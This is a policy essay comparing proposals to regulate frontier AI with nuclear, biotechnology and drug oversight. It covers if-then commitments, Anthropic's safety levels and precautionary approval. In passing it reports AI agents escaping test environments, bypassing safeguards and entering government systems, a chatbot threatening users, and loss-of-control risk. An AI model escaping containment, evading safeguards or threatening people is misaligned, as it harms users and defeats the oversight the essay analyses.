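# Nuclear power and biotechnology as precedents for regulating AI: controlled experiments and government monitoring of known risks

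## What the nuclear and biotechnology comparison claims

Governments allowed nuclear power and biotechnology to grow under supervision because the work that brought the benefits could also do serious harm. A reactor that makes electricity also makes radioactive material, which can poison the surrounding land if it escapes. Biologists can move a gene into a bacterium so that it produces a medicine, but the same techniques could produce a more dangerous bacterium with a different gene. Since 2023 a number of technology executives, politicians and researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should also be developed under government supervision. In the version of the argument discussed here, governments would keep risky work inside controlled experiments and monitor known hazards.

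That proposal contains two mechanisms, and a government could adopt either without the other. Controlled experimentation means trying a technology in stages, under limits on scale, place and exposure, and starting each new stage only if the results of the previous one justify it. An engineer with a new reactor design might build a small one far from any town, run it at low power, and raise the power only if its behaviour matches the calculations. Hazard-triggered oversight begins or tightens when someone identifies a specified hazard. A laboratory might work with an apparently harmless microbe under ordinary rules until a test shows that it can infect people, after which the laboratory is legally required to use sealed cabinets and filtered air and to undergo inspection. A trigger is the finding, event or measured level that sets off a required response, in this case the test result.

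In principle, the mechanisms fit together well, because trials produce evidence about hazards and the regulator uses it to decide where to set the triggers. But a trial needs containment, meaning physical, biological or technical barriers that keep its effects inside it, and someone has to decide how strong to make the barriers before the trial has shown how strong they need to be. So even regulators who wait for evidence start from a guess about danger, and people who accept the whole scheme can still disagree widely about how pessimistic that guess should be.

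### Hazards, risks and what counts as known

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk also takes into account how likely and how severe that harm is. Smallpox in a locked freezer is a grave hazard but a small risk if the lock is good. A regulator can often establish a hazard long before anyone can quantify the risk. For example, it may know that a virus kills people but not how often freezers in a given type of building fail.

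A risk counts as known when people have identified its mechanism and have evidence for it, even if its probability is uncertain and it has not killed anyone. An engineer may understand exactly how a cooling pipe cracks but have little idea how often it will happen, and more testing will narrow that uncertainty. But the reactor may also have a way of failing that nobody has thought of, and nobody can test for that failure or write a trigger for it.

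Some AI risks met this standard in 2026. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) breaking out of test environments, getting into government systems and bypassing safeguards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) treats the loss-of-control incidents of the preceding six months as proof that once-hypothetical risks are now concrete. An agent escaping from its test environment is therefore a known risk. The incidents alone do not show whether such an escape is an early form of the disaster that worries people most, an AI system that humans can no longer stop.

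### When the state acts, and who has to prove what

Knowing about a hazard does not tell a government when to step in. Four regimes give different answers.

| Regime | When the state acts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | After someone has suffered harm | The victim or a prosecutor must prove that the product or its maker caused the harm, and often that the maker was careless |
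| Hazard-triggered oversight | When a test, incident or measurement meets a stated trigger | Whoever asserts the hazard must show that the trigger applies; the developer must then show that its safeguards are adequate |
| Prior approval | Before the activity starts | The developer must show that the activity is safe enough |
| Moratorium | Before the activity starts, for everyone at once | Whoever wants to resume must show that the reasons for the halt no longer hold |

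All four have some counterpart in the current AI debate. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, defends reliance on existing law, with modifications, and cites in support both President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan's support is less clear than Lind suggests, because the post that Lind quotes also calls for pursuing new efforts alongside enforcement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three US proposals that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get prior approval to release an advanced model. Microsoft has asked whether the law should put the most dangerous AI capabilities off-limits, which would be something like a narrow moratorium.

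*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, most clearly follows the hazard-triggered approach to oversight. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and attach required safeguards to each level. The proposal bases this system on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. But it would also place federal examiners with full access inside the leading companies while they build their models, without requiring a trigger first. Real proposals tend to fit more than one row of the table, as this one does.

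### How companies build, test and release frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses a narrower meaning that is common in the policy literature, limiting the term to highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. A law using the broad meaning would cover the leading models whatever they turn out to do, while a law using the narrower one would apply only after someone had made the case that a model could be that dangerous.

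To build such a model, a developer starts with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of data, and a program running on thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's errors. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare these chips to the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, because both are physical inputs that few actors control. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, often by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer.

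Developers don't program a model's abilities individually, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous. For example, testers might ask a model to correct mistakes in a virus-growing procedure and compare its advice with that of trained virologists, or have it try to break into a mock computer network. The result is evidence about a hazard, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, what those people want and how well the safeguards hold, none of which the test measures. A high score is more informative than a low one, because a low score may only mean that the testers ran the test poorly. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus points out that the more of the test material a model has seen in training, the less the test shows about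 how it handles anything new.

Companies do most of this testing themselves. Microsoft proposes adding independent assessors and, for the most advanced models, mandatory government testing before release. At the 2023 hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it. He also defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems while they are still fairly weak so that people can find their faults and institutions can adjust. This is a kind of staged trial, but unlike the tests at the remote reactor, it exposes the public to the system being tested.

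A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests, which allows it to restrict or withdraw the model later, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Klyman and Piliero observe that once the weights are published, very little can stop the model from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little more. It is hard to call an experiment controlled if nobody can end it, so the form of release matters at least as much as the testing before it.

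### Who has drawn the comparison

Much of the current argument goes back to that Senate hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US reactor regulator, and asked Altman whether AI tools needed licences too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to revoke a licence. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he had in mind a US or global agency for the most powerful systems. Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration as a model, with a safety review before mass release and an agency that could monitor products afterwards and recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted both proposals and, according to the Associated Press (2023), wanted rules "at the point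 of risk", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two co-founders. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, for AI efforts above a threshold of capability or computing power. It named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as technologies for which responding only after the fact was not enough. Efforts below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Oversight would therefore depend on how powerful a system was, and nobody would first have to identify a specific hazard.

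Fortune (2025) contrasts Altman's 2023 appearance with his 2025 testimony, in which he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Others have also made the comparison. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed an IAEA-like watchdog for AI in 2023, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Robinson wants AI laboratories to run like airlines or nuclear plants, with enough redundant safeguards that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

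Javorsky argues in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* that the US approach to bioweapons and biotechnology suits AI better than the nuclear one. Klyman and Piliero are sceptical of nuclear analogies, but they want companies to assess advanced models in secure facilities before deployment, under standards like those for research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

These people want quite different things: a licence, an inspectorate, backup safeguards, a secure laboratory. Few of them want the state to wait until it can identify the hazard before acting. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, focuses more narrowly on experiments. It recommends running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing, to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

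### Reactor safety and weapons control

Altman's two nuclear models, a domestic licensing agency and the IAEA, have partly separate histories. Spectator Australia recounts that a single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, oversaw nuclear weapons research, promoted peaceful nuclear energy and enforced the industry's safety rules until 1974, when it was abolished and its functions were split between the NRC and a separate research agency.

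Reactor safety and weapons control are different kinds of problem. Reactor safety is about whether a plant will fail and what will escape if it does. The regulator deals with an operator who wants a licence and may cut corners, but does not want a meltdown. Weapons control is about whether a government is secretly making bomb material. It relies on treaties, export controls and checks on uranium and plutonium, and its inspectors deal with states that may be lying. The IAEA works on both, which is one reason a call for "an IAEA for AI" can mean many different things.

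Scholars disagree about how clearly peaceful and military nuclear programmes can be separated. Klyman and Piliero see hard lines between them, but no such line in AI, where a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich argues that the nuclear line was not inherent in the technology either, that states negotiated it, and that most proliferation crises were about where it lay. This weakens the claim that AI is uniquely hard to divide up, although reactor licensing and arms control are still different activities.

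Civilian reactor safety is the precedent relevant to controlled experiments and known risks. It offers much more guidance on accidents and careless operators than on deliberate harm or rivalry between states. Some of the AI hazards now under discussion fall into the last two categories.

### What a review of the nuclear analogy found

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, has made the most complete survey of this literature. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that paired artificial intelligence with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation". After screening titles, abstracts and introductions and following up reference lists, Hatz kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged substantively with a nuclear case or theory, and made a recommendation.

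The nuclear comparisons fall into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last is about reactor-style safety, and Hatz describes it as relatively new and quite optimistic. Its contributors want a strong outside regulator with technical expertise, monitoring across a system's whole life, and agreement in advance on which incidents developers must report. One of them recommends "affirmative safety", which Hatz calls a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. It requires developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds, which is prior approval or close to it. Today's reactor rules therefore put the burden on the operator, and anyone who cites them as a model for waiting until a hazard appears has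 to explain how they came to do so.

Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the cases are not closely similar. It can supply concepts, as when strategists adapt the theory of nuclear deterrence to AI. It can help identify what will fail. It can also make ambitious proposals respectable, because serious people once considered placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. This is a persuasive answer to the objection that AI is not uranium. But Hatz also says that copying a policy directly requires close similarity, and the claim about controlled experiments and known risks is a claim about policy. The selection rules also matter, because a search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will mostly find writers who believe such lessons exist.

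### Three positions

People who want to tie oversight to known risks would allow experiments within limits and have the government act on hazards for which there is evidence. A rule aimed at a specific hazard has a purpose people can check, and regulators can drop the rule if the hazard turns out not to exist.

Supporters of precaution start from the precautionary principle. Its versions vary in strength, but all hold that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before there is proof of it. Supporters tend to prefer requiring approval in advance, and some prefer a moratorium, because they worry that the first proof of harm may be a disaster.

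Advocates of broader oversight would give the state standing powers over every frontier developer, such as the right to inspect, demand information and be told about incidents, without requiring anyone to identify a risk first. These powers need not block any work, and are meant to catch failures that no predefined trigger covers. Critics can fairly ask what inspectors should look for if they have no particular hazard in mind.

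These camps disagree largely about facts, and the history of reactors and engineered organisms supplies some of them. It can show whether small trials stayed small and exposed the dangers that mattered, whether warnings reached regulators before the serious accidents and anyone acted on them, and whether governments relaxed early rules that turned out to be too strict. The answers may not carry over to AI. RAND thinks that depends partly on whether advanced AI continues to need large resources and physical equipment that somebody can monitor.

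## The case for tying oversight to known risks

Oversight tied to known risks can still be very strict. The economist Joshua Gans, who wrote the Project Syndicate article on small-scale experiments, accepts outright bans where people can identify a harm and weigh it against the benefits. His examples are leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Advocates of this approach object mainly to restrictions whose supporters cannot yet explain how the harm would occur.

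### Aiming at a mechanism

A regulator who understands how a harm happens can interrupt it without restricting other activity. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated high-speed trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply but otherwise allow automated trading to continue.

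A rule may target the wrong danger if regulators don't know how the harm would happen. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), authorities in the early days of steam trains worried mainly that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. A strict speed limit would have slowed every train and done little to prevent explosions. The same article argues against waiting, because inaction also shapes society, and compares it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. But engineers could examine the wreckage of an exploded boiler, so a government that started with the wrong fear could correct its mistake. The chance to correct a mistake after an accident is much less comforting if the first accident might be enormous.

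### What trials can teach

Some faults show up only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the old patient records the tool was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. A regulator who reviewed the same records before launch could easily have approved it.

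Gans (2024) builds an economic model of this kind of learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Regulators in the model do not know how much a harm will matter, and the best pace of adoption depends on how they find out. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because harms surface sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain summary of the study, gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without deployment.

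This result is in tension with Gans's advice to experiment on a small scale. A small trial exposes fewer people, but it also shows less about effects such as job losses, which may appear only when a technology is widely used. Which matters more depends largely on whether the harm can be reversed. A company cannot recall published weights, and even a model that it withdraws may already have helped someone to make a pathogen. Learning from use works best when harms are small and repeated, unlike the AI hazards that worry governments most.

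### Restrictions and their justification

Restrictions also hurt people by keeping products off the market, though the people affected seldom know it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry especially about policies that limit who may have powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing weights. They expect such policies to concentrate the market in a few companies. If most applications ran on the same few models, a single flaw could reach all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safety research would also suffer, because only those companies' researchers would have deep access to the best models.

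A government that acts on conjecture is also hard to hold to account. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a useful set of past cases, as insurers have for car accidents, nor a precise model, as poker players have for a deck of cards. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If an agency refuses a licence because it puts the chance of disaster at 10%, a court has no good way to show that the figure should have been 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this violates a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

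They would rather fund research into whether speculative risks are real. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does disastrous things that nobody intended, speculative because the true risk may be zero and research could help settle whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. But this comparison makes waiting look safer than it is. The asteroid's path did not change while astronomers measured it, whereas AI developers keep building while researchers study the risk, so the hazard may change before the research is finished.

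Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch a badly behaved system early, since it would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 partly support this, because testing did expose the problem. But an escape by definition affects something outside the test, so the early stage was not as safe as it must be for the argument to hold.

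### Acting now or waiting

Whether a government should act now or wait depends largely on whether a warning would come in time. Suppose that a hazard has a 5% chance of being real and would do 1,000 units of harm if uncontrolled. Controls would remove 80% of that harm but cause a certain loss of 20 units. A government that imposes them now loses those 20 units and still faces a 5% chance of the remaining 200 units of harm, which averages 10, so its average total loss is 30 units.

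A government that waits pays for controls only if it gets a warning. Let *d* be the chance that a real hazard produces a warning early enough for the controls to work fully. With a timely warning the government loses 220, the cost of the controls plus the remaining harm, and without one it loses 1,000. The average loss from waiting is therefore 0.05 × [220*d* + 1,000(1 − *d*)], or 50 − 39*d*. This is below 30 only if *d* exceeds 20/39, or about 0.51, so a timely warning of a real hazard has to be slightly more likely than not.

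If the harm is 10,000, the average loss is 120 from acting now and 500 − 399*d* from waiting, so waiting is better only if *d* exceeds 0.95.

| Policy | Average loss if the harm is 1,000 | Average loss if the harm is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | 120 |
| Wait, with no chance of timely warning | 50 | 500 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance | 30.5 | 300.5 |
| Wait, with a 90% chance | 14.9 | 140.9 |
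| Wait, with certain warning | 11 | 101 |

The result also depends on how likely the hazard is to be real and how much controls cost. If the chance that the hazard is real is below 2.5%, waiting is better than acting now against the smaller harm, even if no warning ever comes. For the larger harm, the threshold is 0.25%. Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude can easily fall on both sides of these thresholds. If controls cost 40 instead of 20, acting now against the smaller harm loses 50, which is no better than doing nothing.

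Three of the example's assumptions favour waiting: there are no false alarms, the hazard does no damage before the warning, and controls introduced in a hurry are as cheap and effective as earlier ones. A fourth assumption favours acting now. It is that controls designed before anyone understands the hazard would still remove 80% of the harm, though the speed limit for trains would have removed far less.

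### If-then commitments

Anyone who wants to wait therefore needs early warnings and a response prepared in advance. If-then commitments are meant to provide both. The developer promises, or a regulator requires, that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that development or release will stop if they are not.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example of a tripwire, meaning a capability that would make existing safeguards inadequate. In the example, the tripwire is an AI model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, with a substantial chance of success.

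The developer then needs to test whether the model can help a novice make a weapon. Ideally, testers would have novices with basic equipment and access to the model try to produce one, and compare them with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They can have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the model in a chat window to learn at which steps advice helps most. Usually they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is easier than coaching someone through making a weapon, so a model that does badly probably can't do the coaching, but doing well doesn't show that it can.

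Because the tests are imprecise, Karnofsky would set the trigger to go off when the capability seems near, before it is clearly present. The developer must then ensure that a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice and that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even store it, and would probably have to pause development as it approached the tripwire.

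People who disagree about when, or whether, AI models will become dangerous can still agree to add safeguards once testing shows that a model is dangerous. The safeguards would come soon if dangerous models do, and if none appear, the commitment would require little more than testing.

The comparison with nuclear power is of limited help here. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that the US reactor regulator assesses a limited set of events, those that could damage the core and release radioactivity, whereas the possible harms from AI are much broader and vaguer. A mature understanding of them could take decades to develop. Karnofsky wants companies to publish rough commitments now and revise them often, as they do with their products. Laws are harder to revise, so he suggests that governments start lightly, for example by requiring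 companies to publish their risk practices and submit to outside audits, but letting the companies decide the details. Karnofsky is not a neutral party, because he is married, as he discloses, to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose commitments he discusses.

### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. The version in force in May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

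That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 safeguards. The company had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them. But its policy required them unless it had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, as it had for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could respond quickly because it had started preparing before any model needed the safeguards.

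The additional restrictions on use covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate programs called classifiers monitored users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow class of harmful information. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. The company said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

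Anthropic dealt with a possible hazard quickly and, by its own account, at reasonable cost, but it acted on doubt rather than proof. If oversight applied only to demonstrated hazards, someone would first have had to show that Opus 4 could help make a weapon, and Anthropic would have released the model with weaker safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on the developer, much as prior approval does.

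Later evidence makes the caution look reasonable but does not settle whether it was necessary. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked multiple accounts for using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The blocked accounts do not establish how much the models helped anyone.

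More testing has not settled how much biological risk AI models pose. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but that these tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This is a serious problem for the idea that trials produce the knowledge that rules need. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

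Anthropic rewrote the policy the same month, led by Karnofsky. The new version kept the Level 3 safeguards but dropped the implied commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable, and it turned some stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. If reaching a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they preferred that it admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

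In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI speeds up AI research enough to double the rate of progress. The company may count it as met based on what it expects as well as what it observes, and it did so in November 2026, in a share prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic also admitted there that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to Anthropic's unredacted August report, had calculated that the report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, almost exactly the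 threshold. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

If Anthropic had waited for observed results, it would probably have acted too late, which counts against tying all oversight to demonstrated hazards. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, so the public cannot check it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to exercising power based on conjecture, and their objection applies to companies as well as governments.

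At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive still calls stopping or pausing development itself infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Nine months before the pause, the company had given up its implied commitment to pause, so outsiders had little basis for predicting when a pause would start or what would end it.

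### Who collects the evidence

Politicians have also used the demand for evidence to reject legislation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They also asked for a blueprint that matched possible conditions, such as a demonstrated capability or harm, to policy responses. The AI publication Transformer noted that such a blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments.

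*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that requiring evidence before regulating can stop anyone from getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because an opponent may use the documents in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth launch, in 1986.

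Casper and colleagues also recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They complain that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. A note added later to the article says that some had unlisted affiliations. Such ties do not refute the argument, but they are a good reason to make people state in advance what evidence would change their minds. Filling in the blueprint would do that. Gans's example of chlorofluorocarbons also helps his case less than it seems to. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, the historians Oreskes and Conway explain that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it.

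Casper and colleagues themselves draw a distinction that preserves much of the case for tying oversight to known risks. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. They argue that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban on some kinds of model, but that it is a reason to hurry with duties to register models, report incidents, assess risks and protect whistleblowers. Of the fifteen such measures they list, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025, while the United States had only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since begun to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

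Supporters of evidence-based policy mostly agree. In a later *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it, and they treat expert disagreement as a reason to speed it up. Narayanan, a co-author, also endorses incident reporting and whistleblower protection in his essay with Kapoor. The main remaining dispute is whether governments may restrict models before the evidence arrives.

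Disclosure has drawbacks. Paperwork tends to burden small firms more than large ones, and the information may lead to stricter rules later, so Casper and colleagues are probably too quick to call the downside of registration practically negligible. They answer the worry about stricter rules well, arguing that if people choose such rules after seeing the evidence, evidence-based policy has worked. A harder problem is that a company can report only what it has looked for.

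The invented example gives a rough idea of how much disclosure can help. Suppose a government has only a 40% chance of timely warning. For the smaller harm, waiting then loses 34.4 on average, compared with 30 for acting now. If reporting duties cost 2 and raise the chance to 70%, the loss from waiting falls to 24.7, including their cost, and waiting becomes the better choice. For the larger harm, the same duties help even more, cutting the loss from about 340 to about 223. But acting now would lose only 120, so the government would need controls as well, unless it could be almost certain of a warning.

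## The case for precaution and approval in advance

Supporters of precaution think that with the most advanced AI, governments might get no warning. They disagree about what governments should do, partly because the precautionary principle has two quite different versions.

### Two versions of the principle

Governments adopted the weak version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*. It says that a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it does not specify which measures to take. Most people who want to tie oversight to known risks could accept this principle, since if-then commitments also allow action before the evidence is certain.

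The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of academics and campaigners in Wisconsin in January 1998. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, and drops the condition that precautions be cost-effective.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the precautionary principle to AI, gives California's vetoed bill SB 1047 as an example of legislation proposed before there was proof of harm. A legislative analysis described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

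The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including restriction. A country that bans reactors until their builders prove them safe may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people, so the ban's supporters could not prove it safe either. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone worried about a rogue AI system, for example, may overlook the patients who would have lived if AI had found a drug sooner.

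The usual reply is to limit the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle like this. A government cannot undo an extinction, but it can later allow a useful model that it delayed, even though that comes too late for patients who died in the meantime. The reply works well when only one of the options could be catastrophic. But if halting development might let a hostile state build the most powerful AI first, the principle again forbids both halting and continuing, and the government has to compare probabilities. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that anyone who assigns an infinite loss to one imagined disaster can justify any restriction, however unlikely the disaster.

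### Approval as practised with drugs

The strong version of the precautionary principle needs a procedure by which a developer can meet the burden of proof, and drug regulation has a well-developed one. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of US drug regulation, calls it approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to run experiments on a new product before selling it, and can refuse to allow the sale based on the results. The definition excludes licences that anyone can get by paying a fee.

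A company with a promising drug first tests it on animals. In Phase I, it gives the drug to people without the disease to look for basic toxicity. In Phases II and III, it gives the drug to patients to find out whether it is safe for them and works. The company then submits a large dossier of results, and the regulator approves or refuses the drug. Even after approval, the regulator can demand more trials, often called Phase IV, or take the drug off the market.

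Supporters of precaution and supporters of controlled experiments could want much the same trials. They differ over the default, which for a drug is to stay off the market until the regulator approves it. The regulator's veto also leads companies to run more experiments than they otherwise would, because its standard is higher than their own. Since most of their profits come from new drugs, companies also have good reason to behave well towards the agency that will judge the next one.

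Carpenter doubts that the drug approval system would transfer easily to frontier AI. A molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so regulators can pool results from thousands of patients. But people can cheaply adapt an AI model after its developer finishes it. If every variant needs approval, the regulator will have too many to examine properly. If only the original needs approval, a dangerous variant may escape review.

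Drug regulators also know what to look for. They can count cases of liver damage and estimate how often a drug causes it, but medicine took a century or more to reach that point. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that takes over a power grid. Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models describe harms that have not happened yet, using war games and even fiction. This could help regulators find hazards, but a court would rightly want stronger evidence than an imagined scenario before upholding the refusal of a licence.

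Enforcement may also be harder for AI. A drug company can't easily hide a clinical trial, but an AI developer might train a model in secret, although its use of computing power and electricity could reveal it. Even drug companies neglect experiments once they have approval. By 2013, they had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for new drugs approved in 2008. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and does no harm, but someone could steal an AI model that failed its tests and run it.

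Carpenter still thinks that governments could try approval in a modest form, perhaps starting with registration and reporting. He also sees a possible shortcut in cancer drug regulation, where regulators approve many drugs based on whether tumours shrink rather than waiting to see whether patients live longer. A similar early indicator for AI might be how easily testers can get a model to ignore its safeguards. But doctors can check tumour shrinkage against what later happens to patients, while there are no past AI catastrophes to check an indicator against. In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador argues more firmly for approval, but he too lists groundwork that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models.

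### How safe is safe enough

A regulator with a veto has to decide how much risk to accept. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum risk for each category of harm and that developers show they are below it. The absence of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major biological threat created with AI or a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

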